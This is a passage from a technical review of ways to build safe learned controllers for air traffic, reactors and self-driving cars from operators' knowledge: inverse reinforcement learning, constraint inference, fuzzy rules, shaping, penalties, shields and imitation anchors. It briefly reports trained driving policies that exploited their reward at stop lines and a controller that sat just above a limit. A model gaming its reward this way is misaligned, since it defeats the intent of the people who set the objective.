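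This is good evidence that a controller can carry out an expert's intention more accurately than the expert. But the intention was a flight path, which is much easier to estimate from recordings than an air traffic controller's reasons for caution. The demonstrations also supplied so many parts of the system that it is hard to tell how much the inferred reward contributed to its success.

### Inferring what is off limits

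A reward describes how much of one thing an operator will give up for another. Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues that rewards suit behaviour an operator would rather avoid, but not behaviour that must never happen, such as a collision. Constraint inference estimates these prohibitions directly.

One way to find what operators are protecting is to have people watch a robot and note when they think it has become unsafe. Scobee tried this, but points out that it provides information only when things are already going badly. Scobee and Shankar Sastry developed a second method, which learns from safe and successful demonstrations. It starts with a known reward for the task, such as reaching the destination quickly, and looks for routes that would earn a high reward but that the operator never takes.

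The maximum entropy formula turns this into a calculation. A ban removes the forbidden paths from the sum Z(θ), which makes the remaining paths more probable. If the forbidden paths had a share p of the total probability, the ban makes n independent demonstrations that all avoid them (1/(1 − p))ⁿ times as likely. The best-fitting ban removes the most probability without excluding any demonstration.

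Suppose four of ten equally good routes cross a region X, and six demonstrations all avoid it. Without a ban on crossing X, the probability that all six avoid it by chance is 0.6⁶, or about 0.047. With a ban, the probability is 1, so the demonstrations are about 21 times more likely with a ban than without one. If only one route in ten crosses X, the probability without a ban is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and the demonstrations are only 1.9 times more likely with a ban. It would then take about 29 demonstrations, all avoiding X, to reach a factor of 21. If one route in a thousand crosses X, it would take more than 3,000.

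Even a factor of 21 can be weak evidence. If an engineer thought beforehand that a ban on X was 1% likely, the six demonstrations would raise that to only about 18%. An engineer who checked 50 regions like X could also expect two or three of them to go unvisited by chance.

Limits that normal work seldom tests are hard to infer. An air traffic controller works with the 5-mile separation minimum all day, and the logs are full of manoeuvres that only make sense because of it. A reactor operator may go years without any reason to approach a dangerous state, so the logs would look much the same whether or not the operator considered it forbidden. Many of the limits that prevent disasters are probably of this kind.

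Mistakes in the assumed reward cause trouble too. If operators avoid a region because it is bumpy, and the reward leaves out comfort, the method can mistake a mild preference for a prohibition. It can just as easily miss a real prohibition. If it assumes that operators never break a strict ban, one operator's lapse is enough for it to treat a region as permitted, even when everybody else avoids that region for good reason.

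### Asking for a judgement

Experienced people can also judge behaviour they did not produce. This could help with rare situations, since a simulator can generate an emergency and an operator can say which of two responses was better. So far, however, little of the evidence comes from the judgements of working operators.

Agarwal, Andrews and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Evaluation of Excavator Operators using Learned Reward Functions*, used an automatic score to identify expert operators. They recorded 40 people steering a simulated excavator's arm past obstacles, while a program deducted points for infractions such as knocking over a pole. The seven people who lost fewer than 25 of 100 points counted as experts. Neural networks learned the pattern of engine use and infractions from five of these experts, and a controller in training earned more reward the closer it came to that pattern.

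A controller rewarded only for reaching its goal committed 35 infractions. Adding a reward for matching the experts' safety reduced this to 0, and adding both rewards reduced it to 1. But the designers' own list of infractions determined who counted as an expert, and the safety reward measured how closely the controller matched the experts' record on that list. The study did not test a plain penalty for each infraction, which might have worked equally well.

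Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026), in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, did ask a person. They simulated a reactor in which microorganisms make penicillin. The aim is to produce as much as possible in a fixed time while keeping the concentration of microorganisms, the biomass, below 3.7 moles per litre so that there is enough oxygen. A process expert looked at pairs of ten-minute clips and chose the one with better control. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that a neural network assigns to the two clips, training assumes that the expert prefers the first with probability

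exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the maximum entropy formula with only two paths to choose from.

The researchers collected 2,133 comparisons, but not all came directly from the expert. They noticed rules in the expert's choices, such as rejecting a clip that broke the biomass limit when the other did not, and had a program label the pairs these rules covered. The expert judged the rest, many of which involved a choice between more penicillin now and more biomass, which would produce penicillin faster later. The paper does not say whether the expert had ever operated a plant.

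The researchers then used the learned reward to improve a deliberately mediocre controller, which averaged a score of 96.4 and broke the limit three times in 100 simulated batches. The slower optimising program that it imitated scored 116.2. The researchers also tried a hand-written reward, a combination of the two rewards, and clips of different lengths. They trained 25 controllers with each of the learned, hand-written and combined rewards, and reported the best three for every version.

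| Reward | Scores of the best three | Limit violations |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 108.9, 105.8, 104.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Expert comparisons, 10-minute clips | 106.8, 106.5, 103.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hand-written plus comparisons | 110.1, 104.3, 100.9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Comparisons, 5-minute clips | 101.7, 99.2, 94.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Comparisons, 20-minute clips | 111.5, 109.2, 101.4 | 283, 171, 0 |
| Comparisons, mixed lengths | 108.4, 108.3, 108.2 | 0, 0, 0 |

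Gerold and colleagues favour combining the hand-written reward with the comparisons, but their evidence comes from a single controller. The second and third best controllers trained on the combination did worse than their counterparts trained on the hand-written reward alone. The score is also just the hand-written reward without its penalty for violations, so it cannot measure anything else the expert knew.

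Clip length made a clearer difference. A rejected clip has one label for its whole length, which doesn't show when things went wrong. Labels on five-minute clips located the biomass limit well but undervalued growing more biomass. In twenty-minute clips, the expert could see the later benefit of extra biomass and often preferred it, and two of the three controllers went over the limit.

The team also trained controllers directly on the comparisons, without first inferring a reward. The best one scored 112.2 but exceeded the concentration limit 1,857 times, by small amounts, because it settled just above the limit instead of just below it.

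The biomass limit was a known number that the researchers had already put into both the labelling program and the hand-written reward, so nobody needed to infer it. The expert's judgement was more useful for choosing between penicillin now and biomass for later, which the hand-written reward did not cover.

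## The case for writing the practice down and enforcing it

When people already know a limit, as they did with the biomass in the penicillin reactor, they can write it down. Written rules are attractive mainly because other people can check them, by reading them and by testing each one on the situations it covers. If something goes wrong, investigators can find the rule responsible and change it without retraining the rest. None of this is easy with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands of numbers that mean little individually. Engineers still build rule-based controllers, such as Hawk, a recent prototype agent for air traffic control.

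The first difficulty is that operators use words like "rather high" and "a little", while a valve needs a number. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh proposed in 1965, allows a statement to be partly true, and engineers soon used it to turn such words into numbers.

### From an operator's words to a number

Suppose an operator says, "If the temperature is rather high, close the valve a little." An ordinary program would need a cut-off, say 210°C, and would do nothing at 209.9°C. With fuzzy logic, an engineer might decide that "rather high" rises steadily from false at 200°C to completely true at 220°C, then falls back to false by 240°C. "A little" could mean 5% of the valve's travel. A second rule might close the valve by 20% when the temperature is very high, with "very high" rising from false at 220°C to completely true at 240°C.

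At 225°C, "rather high" is then 0.75 true and "very high" is 0.25 true. A simple way to combine the two rules is to average their actions, using these numbers as weights:

(0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 20%) / (0.75 + 0.25) = 8.75%.

At 230°C the result is 12.5%. The valve moves smoothly as the temperature changes, and the operator can still read the rules. But the engineer chose all the numbers, and they need checking as much as the words do.

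In *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant* (1974), Ebrahim Mamdani, an engineer at Queen Mary College in London, described using fuzzy rules to run a small steam engine in his laboratory. He and Assilian took the rules from a human operator, as described in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (Mamdani and Assilian, 1999), a reprint of a 1975 paper. They had meant to study how people might work with a learning controller, but the stated rules did "far better than expected" without any learning. In *Application of Fuzzy Logic to Approximate Reasoning Using Linguistic Synthesis* (1977), Mamdani reported uses in pilot plants and in practice. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, dates the first industrial use to 1975, when a fuzzy-controlled cement kiln began operating in Denmark.

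*Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* (Mamdani and Gaines, 1976) includes an early trial from a British steel plant. Carter and Hague, of the British Steel Corporation, used fuzzy rules to control the water added to a mixture of iron ore and coke before it is baked. If the mixture is too dry, air cannot get through it, and if it is too wet, it turns to sludge. Under manual control, operators chose a valve setting once an hour or once a shift. Compared with manual control, the fuzzy rules reduced the variation in how easily air passed through the mixture by 40%. The plant's existing automatic controller typically reduced it by between 20% and 40%.

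In a second trial, the fuzzy controller reduced variation by only 23% until the engineers halved the scale of its actions, which raised the reduction to 38%. When they doubled the scale, variation was slightly greater than under manual control. The fuzzy controller therefore did about as well as the conventional one, but its success depended heavily on this scale. Its rules also used the same two quantities as a conventional controller, the present error and the running total of past errors, so the trial provides little evidence about the value of operators' knowledge.

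### Braking a train

Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara relied more directly on operators in *A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control* (2002), an English version of a 1983 paper. Unlike the crane drivers who could not explain their technique, train drivers could describe how they braked for a station. They thought ahead to the comfort of the ride, the running time and where the train would stop.

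The researchers turned this into a few rules for the brake, which had nine settings, called notches. One rule keeps the current notch if that would lead to a good stop. Others change it by one, two or three notches if the result would be both comfortable and accurate. Ten times a second, a program predicts where the train would stop under each option and gives each rule the score of its least satisfied condition. It then follows the rule with the highest score.

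The comfort score depends on how recently the brake notch changed and by how much. After a change of one notch, it is zero for the first second, then rises to its maximum at 1.5 seconds. After a change of three, it reaches the maximum at 2.5 seconds. This discourages constant small corrections. The program also estimates the real strength of the brakes by working out how quickly the train is slowing whenever the notch has stayed the same for about two seconds. The researchers took this method from the drivers' strategy.

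In simulations with gentle slopes and brakes up to 30% stronger or weaker than expected, the train stopped within 10 centimetres of its target. It changed notches half as often as under a conventional controller that followed a fixed speed curve. The conventional controller followed the curve more closely, but as Yasunobu and colleagues point out, that matters little in driving a train. A fuzzy train-control system went into service on the subway in Sendai, Japan, in 1987, but these figures come from the earlier simulations.

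Rules like these take a lot of work to write. In *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, Camacho and Brazdil (2001) report that Yasunobu and Hasegawa successfully applied the same technique to cranes in 1986, but call the approach "very time consuming" and see this as a reason to learn rules from recordings.

Readable rules also do not guarantee that the whole system will behave well. At the workshop that led to the 1976 proceedings, an engineer named Hammond objected that no suitable theory existed for showing that fuzzy controllers were stable, meaning that they would not make a plant swing further and further from its target. Mamdani replied that stability proofs rest on inexact models anyway, and that rules based on common sense could not produce a runaway. Carter and Hague's simulations, in the same volume, did produce one, although it developed more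 gradually than with a conventional controller. Another participant, Smith, was less concerned about stability because he worked on systems such as air traffic control, which he did not believe would ever run without a person in the loop.

### Four ways to make a learned controller follow a rule

Unlike a fuzzy controller, whose rules determine its actions, a learned controller uses a neural network, so designers have to add a written norm through training or through a separate check on the network's output.

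| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The best policy stays the same | A score for every situation |
| Penalty | The best policy breaks the rule only when the expected gain exceeds the price | A price, and a realistic simulator |
| Constraint | Average violations stay below a threshold, if training succeeds | A threshold, and a realistic simulator |
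| Shield | The controller never breaks the rule, if the model is right | A formal rule, and a model of everything that might happen |

#### Shaping that cancels out

Potential-based shaping gives the controller extra reward for moving to better situations. The designer assigns each situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward when the controller moves from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this cannot change which policy is best. To see why, add up the extra rewards over a run of T steps, discounted in the usual way:

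[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The terms in between cancel. The potential at the end shrinks towards zero in a long run, or the designer can set it to zero wherever a run ends. That leaves −Φ(s₀). All policies start in the same situation, so this term adds the same amount to every policy's total and leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

This means shaping cannot impose ensured separation on a reward that favours speed. Suppose the potential is 10 when two aircraft would stay apart without further instructions and 0 otherwise, and ignore discounting. Clearing the climbing aircraft straight through loses 10 points, but turning it out of the way a minute later regains them. The cautious plan neither loses nor gains points, so both plans end up with the same extra reward. The bonus for reaching cruising level quickly therefore still favours the riskier plan.

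Shaping can speed up learning by giving the controller feedback long before it reaches its goal. In *Automated Reward Shaping via Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Pressurizer Level Control* (2026), Seoung and Lee trained a controller to adjust the water level in a simulated reactor's pressurizer, the vessel that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. A second learning program chose the potential. In the most successful of the runs that lowered the level to 50%, this program set the highest potential at 54.9%. An ordinary bonus at 54.9% might have taught the controller to hold the water at that level, but a potential cannot make that the best policy. Seoung and Lee report that shaping made learning faster, but all eight of their reported runs used it, so those results include no unshaped run for comparison.

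#### Rewards derived from requirements

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, calculate the potential automatically from written requirements. They sort these into safety, target and comfort. For a car on a track, the safety requirement is never to hit a wall, the target is to complete a lap in time, and five comfort requirements cover such things as smooth steering and staying near the centre. Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1, and the potential is

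Φ = safety + safety × target + safety × target × (sum of comfort scores).

Halfway round the lap, when the safety score is 1 and the target score is 0.5, comfort counts for half its full value. If the safety score drops to 0, nothing else counts. The method fixes the order of the three classes, so the engineer only has to assign each requirement to a class, without choosing a weight for it.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated tasks, including driving and walking robots, with ten training runs per task. The resulting controllers completed the tasks about as reliably as controllers trained on rewards hand-written by experts. Two older methods, which scored the requirements as a single logical formula, tended to produce controllers that either rushed unsafely towards the target or were too cautious to reach it. Controllers trained with the new method also drove one-tenth-scale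 cars on a real track.

Berducci and colleagues prove that their potential leaves the best policy unchanged. The underlying reward is given only for reaching the target, and a crash ends the run, so in theory comfort should not affect which policy is best. Yet controllers trained without the comfort requirements gave less comfortable rides. This is probably because many policies reach the target about equally well, and training stops before it finds a perfect one. The potential can then affect which of these policies training finds, but nothing in the underlying reward keeps the controller on a comfortable one.

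That may be enough for smooth steering, but safety needs something stronger. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the same kind of potential only for the target and comfort requirements, and turns the safety requirements into constraints.

#### Paying for violations

A penalty changes which policy is best, because the controller can't recover the lost reward. But the best policy will still incur the penalty if the gain is large enough or, as with failed radio calls, if the penalty rarely applies.

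In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch try to make the penalty less arbitrary by basing it on a mathematical model of a vehicle, including its braking and speed limits. They use a theorem prover to show that any controller that follows the model's rules is safe, then penalise the learned controller according to how far its actions depart from those rules. But they acknowledge that the relative size of the penalty and the reward for reaching the goal entirely determines which takes priority. The proof applies only within the model, so it doesn't cover a controller that learns to break the rules because doing so increases its total reward.

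Qian and Mitsch suggest penalizing violations more heavily by cubing the penalty. A violation of size 2 then receives a penalty of 8, but one of size 0.5 receives only 0.125, so cubing lowers the penalty for small violations. The sizes also depend on the units, since the formula compares speeds, positions and accelerations. Even a car with better brakes than the model assumed can receive a penalty, which is why Qian and Mitsch let engineers scale each part separately.

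The effect of such weights can be hard to predict, as Seoung and Lee's results show. When the controller had to raise the water level, increasing the weight on falling below the target from 0 to 20 times the weight on accuracy reduced their measure of undershoot from 4.06 to 2.90, but raised the average squared error from 50.7 to 88.4. When the controller had to lower the level, a weight of 10 improved both measures.

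#### Setting a limit on the average

With a constraint, the designer chooses how much violation to accept and leaves the price to the training algorithm. The problem becomes to

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d.

If a run is scored 1 when aircraft lose separation and 0 otherwise, a threshold of d = 0.001 allows them to lose separation in one run in a thousand. A common training method raises the penalty for violations while the violation rate is above the threshold and lowers it when the rate falls below.

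This is closer to how a regulator might think about risk, but the guarantee covers only the average. A controller could stay within the limit by performing very well on ordinary days and dangerously in an unusual wind. It will also exceed the limit many times while it is learning. Showing with 95% confidence that the true loss rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a loss. And if radio failures are too rare in the simulator, the controller may meet the limit there and exceed it in service.

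#### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield enforces the rule at every step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) begin with a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time. The rule can be a simple limit, such as a minimum water level, or it can include a duration, such as keeping a valve open for at least three seconds after opening it. They also need a coarse model of the environment that lists the situations that could follow each action.

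A program then works out which actions to allow:

1. Mark every situation that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every other situation from which events could force the system into a marked one, whatever the controller did.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to mark.
4. Allow only actions that are certain to keep the system in unmarked situations.

A shield can make a car brake long before it reaches a cliff, because the program also marks as unsafe any situation near the edge where braking would be too late, and any faster approach that would inevitably lead to one. The shield can either give the learned controller a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the controller's choice if it is unsafe. Both arrangements work during training and in service, and the guarantee does not depend on how well the controller has learned.

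Unlike a penalty, a shield also treats rare events the same as common ones. Suppose the rule forbids a loss of separation, and the model includes the possibility that the next radio call will fail. Clearing the climbing aircraft straight through could then lead to a violation that nobody can prevent, so the shield blocks that clearance. It does so however rarely calls fail, because the calculation depends only on whether failure is possible. The shield therefore enforces ensured separation even though nobody wrote that practice down as a rule.

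However, the shield will not block the gamble if the engineers leave radio failure out of the model. If they allow for too much, such as any pilot turning in any direction at any moment, there may be no safe actions left. Someone has to decide which failures are credible, and experienced operators are obvious people to ask.

Qian and Mitsch also warn that using a shield during training can make a controller less safe in operation unless it has specifically learned to return to safe situations. A controller that has always had a shield to stop it may have no experience of recovering on its own, and it would then be a mistake to remove the shield after training.

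### When rules conflict

A common objection to written rules is that they contradict one another. Berducci and colleagues give an example from their driving task, in which two sensible rules together cause a crash. A car that keeps above its minimum speed and never steers beyond a comfortable angle has a minimum turning radius, and it will hit the wall on a bend that is too sharp for it.

The usual reply is to rank the rules. Censi and colleagues proposed this for self-driving cars in 2019, with what they called rulebooks. Berducci and colleagues describe a rulebook as a hierarchy of requirements for evaluating the behaviour a planning program produces. Under a strict ranking, two plans are compared on the most important rule first, and a lower rule matters only if they tie on every rule above it.

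Suppose a lorry has broken down in front of a car, and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line. Avoiding collisions comes first, so the car must wait while there is oncoming traffic. Once the road is clear, the car goes round if reaching the destination ranks above not crossing the line. Otherwise it waits until somebody moves the lorry. A written ranking doesn't settle which order is right, but it lets a regulator see the choice and object before the car is on the road.

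Strict rankings can also produce absurd results. If the top rule is to keep aircraft as far apart as possible, then an extra metre of separation justifies any amount of delay, and an empty sector ranks best. Designers can avoid this by making the rule a threshold, so that 5 miles satisfies it and the next rule applies. But then the precautions that air traffic controllers take when aircraft are 6 miles apart don't count in the ranking unless someone adds another rule for them.

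The number of rules is also a problem. Berducci and colleagues note that a self-driving car has to consider more than 200. Their method has worked with up to seven, and they call handling large numbers of conflicting requirements an open challenge.

### When rules run out

Ranking does not help when no rule covers the situation, and even a routine procedure leaves a lot out. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) found this in *AutoGraph* when they automated procedures for the digital control room of a nuclear plant. One instruction is to check whether a certain pressure is 13.86 megapascals. The written procedure names the panel but not the steps to reach it, so the operator has to open the flowchart menu, choose the nuclear island, open the right panel and locate the reading.

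Xiao and colleagues recorded where people clicked in a simulator and used the recordings to map its interface by hand. Each button, panel or reading became a point on the map, with its name and screen position, and links showed which panel contained which reading. To carry out an instruction, the software finds the matching reading, works out the route to it and clicks through the screens. The map would need updating whenever the interface changed.

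The researchers compared the software with six graduate students in nuclear science on a simulator of a two-reactor Chinese plant. The students worked through five procedures with 29 checks in total, and whoever finished first got a reward. The software was faster in every procedure. The students skipped no steps, which the researchers attribute to a card on which the students circled each action before doing it and crossed it off afterwards. But the students made two errors on one check, which involved the reading 7018684.0. If each student did that check once, the error rate was one in three, while the researchers' model of human reliability predicted less than 1%.

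Xiao and colleagues compared the software with the students only on speed, and the students were neither licensed operators nor working at a normal pace. The tasks were also simpler than most of what operators do. Each of the 29 instructions was to check whether a reading had a particular value, and none covered what to do if it did not.

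## The case for optimising results and using human data as a restraint

A simulator can supply situations that procedures and recordings leave out, and can put a controller through the same burst pipe or careless overtaking ten thousand times without hurting anyone. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) makes this argument for cars, where training in simulation produces many dangerous encounters that are "vanishingly rare in human driving logs". People persuaded by this argument train controllers for safe results and use human data sparingly, or not at all.

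They also complain that imitation penalises good answers. In a nuclear reactor, several movements of the control rods can bring the power to the same level, but a controller trained to copy one recorded movement is penalised for choosing another that works just as well. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) instead judged their controller, a small language model trained on synthetic examples, by running its commands in a reactor simulator and checking the power. After 1,000 examples it came within 1% of the target power in 6% of tests, and after 100,000 it did so in 92%. But each test was a single manoeuvre under normal conditions, and the team did not use reinforcement learning, so the result supports judging controllers by outcomes more than it supports training them that way.

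### Driving without human data

Most of the evidence about training comes from driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple in which a policy learned to drive without any recordings of people. The policy trained by self-play, meaning that it controlled everyone on the road, so the other drivers improved as it did.

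Each simulated world has up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, which start at random points on one of eight maps and head for random destinations. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one server with eight graphics processors. Most of that driving was uneventful, so the training program threw away up to 80% of it and learned from the moments when one action was clearly better or worse than the others.

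The reward encourages the policy to reach its destination, avoid collisions and keep to the middle of its lane. It also penalises running red lights, ignoring stop signs, and accelerating or braking too sharply. The reward weights vary randomly between road users, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy receives its own reward weights as an input but not anyone else's, so it must learn to cope with bad drivers it cannot identify in advance.

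A single policy trained this way beat the best specialised systems on three public benchmarks, two of them based on recordings of real traffic. On one of these it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and its fault. In a separate simulation it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres between crashes reported to the police.

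That comparison favours the policy. Every other road user in the simulation was a copy of it with the weights set for safety, and the simulator supplied their positions directly, without cameras. The human figure also depends on what counts as a crash and where people are driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite another estimate of one crash every 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco, and they make no claim about real roads. GIGAFLOW's pedestrians obey the same equations of motion as its cars, so *SHRED* (2026), a newer system that also trains without demonstrations, gives pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving.

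Even without recordings, the policy learned some human practice through its reward. For example, its designers penalised it for not stopping at red lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward "minimalistic", but Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms in it and regard this as a lot of work. Eugene Vinitsky co-wrote both papers.

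*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to train driving policies for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, with similar ideas. In purpose-built test scenes, the policies almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without colliding, but they did worse than GIGAFLOW on two of its benchmarks. They exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Self-play may encourage this reliance, because a driver that has only met copies of itself can learn to count on them giving way.

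### Habits that only copies share

Many policies can earn a reward for safe arrival, and some work only if everyone adopts them. Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right if all cars do it, so self-play could settle on either. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive sideways or in reverse. Programs that learned the negotiation game Diplomacy entirely by self-play similarly developed conventions that worked among themselves but poorly with people. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

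Human recordings can show which solution people have chosen. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), from Waymo, added simple rewards to imitation learning from more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes that the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenes, adding the rewards reduced failures by more than 38%, which fits ChauffeurNet's suggestion that merging might need reinforcement learning. But this approach still needs a large collection of human driving. The alternative is to train mostly in simulation and penalise the policy for straying too far from what people do.

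### What the penalty does

Write τ for the anchor policy, which is usually a behavioural clone, and π for the controller's own policy. For a single choice, let A(a) be the advantage of action a, meaning how much more reward it earns than a standard alternative. The aim is to maximise

Σ π(a)A(a) − λ·KL(π‖τ), where KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree, and grows as π favours actions that are rare under τ. The number λ sets the price. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof that the best policy is proportional to

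τ(a) · exp(A(a)/λ).

Suppose air traffic controllers clear a climbing aircraft straight through another's level 1% of the time and stop it below the other aircraft 99% of the time, and the reward favours speed, giving the direct climb an advantage of 1 and the stop an advantage of 0. With λ = 0.5, the direct climb gets a weight of 0.01 × e² ≈ 0.074 and the stop gets 0.99, so the learned controller chooses the direct climb about 7% of the time. With λ = 0.2, the direct climb's weight rises to 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48, and the learned controller chooses it about 60% of the time.

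The anchor therefore discourages abandoning ensured separation but doesn't prevent it. As with a penalty for breaking a written rule, the effect depends on the size of the penalty relative to the reward. The advantage is that the designer doesn't have to state the practice, or even notice it.

An action the anchor never takes keeps a probability of zero, however large its advantage. This is reassuring if the action is reckless, but not if it is the right response to an emergency missing from the recordings. If the anchor gives an emergency turn a probability of one in a million and λ = 0.2, the turn needs an advantage of about 2.8 before the controller makes it half the time. Preventing a collision might well be worth that much, but the controller can learn this only if the simulator includes the emergency and the reward scores it correctly.

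Some designers swap the two policies and use KL(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) log(τ(a)/π(a)). This penalises a controller for giving up what people do, and is much more lenient about adding something they don't. If air traffic controllers never make the direct climb, and the learned controller makes it with probability p, the quantity to maximise is

p + λ log(1 − p),

which is greatest at p = 1 − λ. The controller will therefore do something no operator does half the time at λ = 0.5, and 80% of the time at λ = 0.2.

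| How often operators climb directly | Penalty | Controller, λ = 0.5 | Controller, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | KL(policy‖anchor) | 7% | 60% |
| 1% | KL(anchor‖policy) | 51% | 80% |
| Never | KL(policy‖anchor) | 0% | 0% |
| Never | KL(anchor‖policy) | 50% | 80% |

An anchor can also lead a controller to behaviour it would struggle to find alone, even if the anchor isn't expert. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car boxed in by two slow vehicles. The car can escape by braking, dropping back and going round them, but braking loses reward at first, so a controller learning by trial and error seldom discovers the benefit. They wrote a simple rule-based controller that performs the manoeuvre, penalised departures from it early in training, and added its runs to the learning examples.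 They report better driving as a result. The anchor here was a written heuristic, so it passed on the engineers' idea of good driving rather than recorded practice.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues studied how much human data an anchor needs. They call their method "spiced self-play" because a small amount of human data is supposed to change the whole result. Their deliberately simple reward gives +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and nothing for keeping to a lane or driving smoothly.

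The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenes. The researchers used only the path of Waymo's own car, driven by an expert. They trained anchors on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of this driving. Each policy then trained by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of simulated driving, which takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The penalty was KL(anchor‖policy), the more lenient direction, with λ = 0.075. It applied in the situations the policy itself reached, where covariate shift can make the anchor unreliable.

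In the main test, each policy drove one car in 10,000 new scenes while every other road user repeated its recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. The researchers compared the results with those of SMART, an imitation model trained on the whole dataset, equivalent to 52 days of driving.

| Policy | Human driving copied | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
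|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART (imitation) | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes to 3 hours of human driving data, the rate of at-fault collisions was about a third of the rate without human data and less than half that of the imitation model. The restrained policy did much more than copy the anchor. By itself, the anchor trained on 30 minutes of data reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, compared with 97% for the policy it restrained.

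The remaining crashes were also milder. Without an anchor, an estimated 23.3% of at-fault collisions would change the speed of the policy's car by more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With an anchor, the figure was 2.0%. That is probably a single crash, because the percentages reported for the anchored policy fit a total of 51 collisions, although the paper lists 62. The reduction is large, but its exact size is uncertain.

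The anchored policies left more space and gave way more often. They averaged 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the unanchored policy. The training method encourages haste because it discounts later rewards by 1% for every tenth of a second, so arriving after 38 steps is worth about 30% more than arriving after 64. People want to arrive on time but don't usually drive as fast as they can. Half an hour of recordings was enough to transfer some of that restraint to the policies without a reward term for it.

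#### What the anchor did not improve

Overall, the results are less favourable to the anchor. The policy without human data reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 96.7% of scenes, compared with 96.8% for the policy with the 30-minute anchor. The anchored policy had fewer collisions but left the road more than twice as often. This may be partly because it imitated errors in the recordings. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' actions through the simulator, 1.2% of the runs counted as leaving the road, partly because the simulator rounds each movement to fixed steps.

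Collisions that were not the policy's fault became more common too. They happened in 0.6% of scenes without an anchor, 1.3% with the 30-minute anchor and 2.5% with the 10-minute anchor, which is why total collisions rose in the last case. This may be because the anchored car drives more slowly and a replayed car behind it cannot brake.

The same limitation makes it hard to know how any of these policies would perform among people. Real drivers slow down, wave each other through and take offence, while the replayed ones carry on as recorded. A policy can even become too closely fitted to the replayed traffic. Policies that the researchers trained directly against it caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes there, but in 0.8–1.2% when they met copies of themselves. Cornelisse and colleagues accept that performance on real roads remains an open question.

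A further test used the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often. At-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% for policies with anchors trained on at least 30 minutes of driving, compared with 4.9% for self-play alone and 2.7% for the imitation model. The anchored policies had therefore lost most of their lead over imitation in the scenes that needed the most coordination, although the paper states that they kept the same lead as before. The anchors made less difference with simple rule-based drivers that could react. The at-fault rate was then 3.8% without an anchor and between 2.2% and 3.6% with the same anchors.

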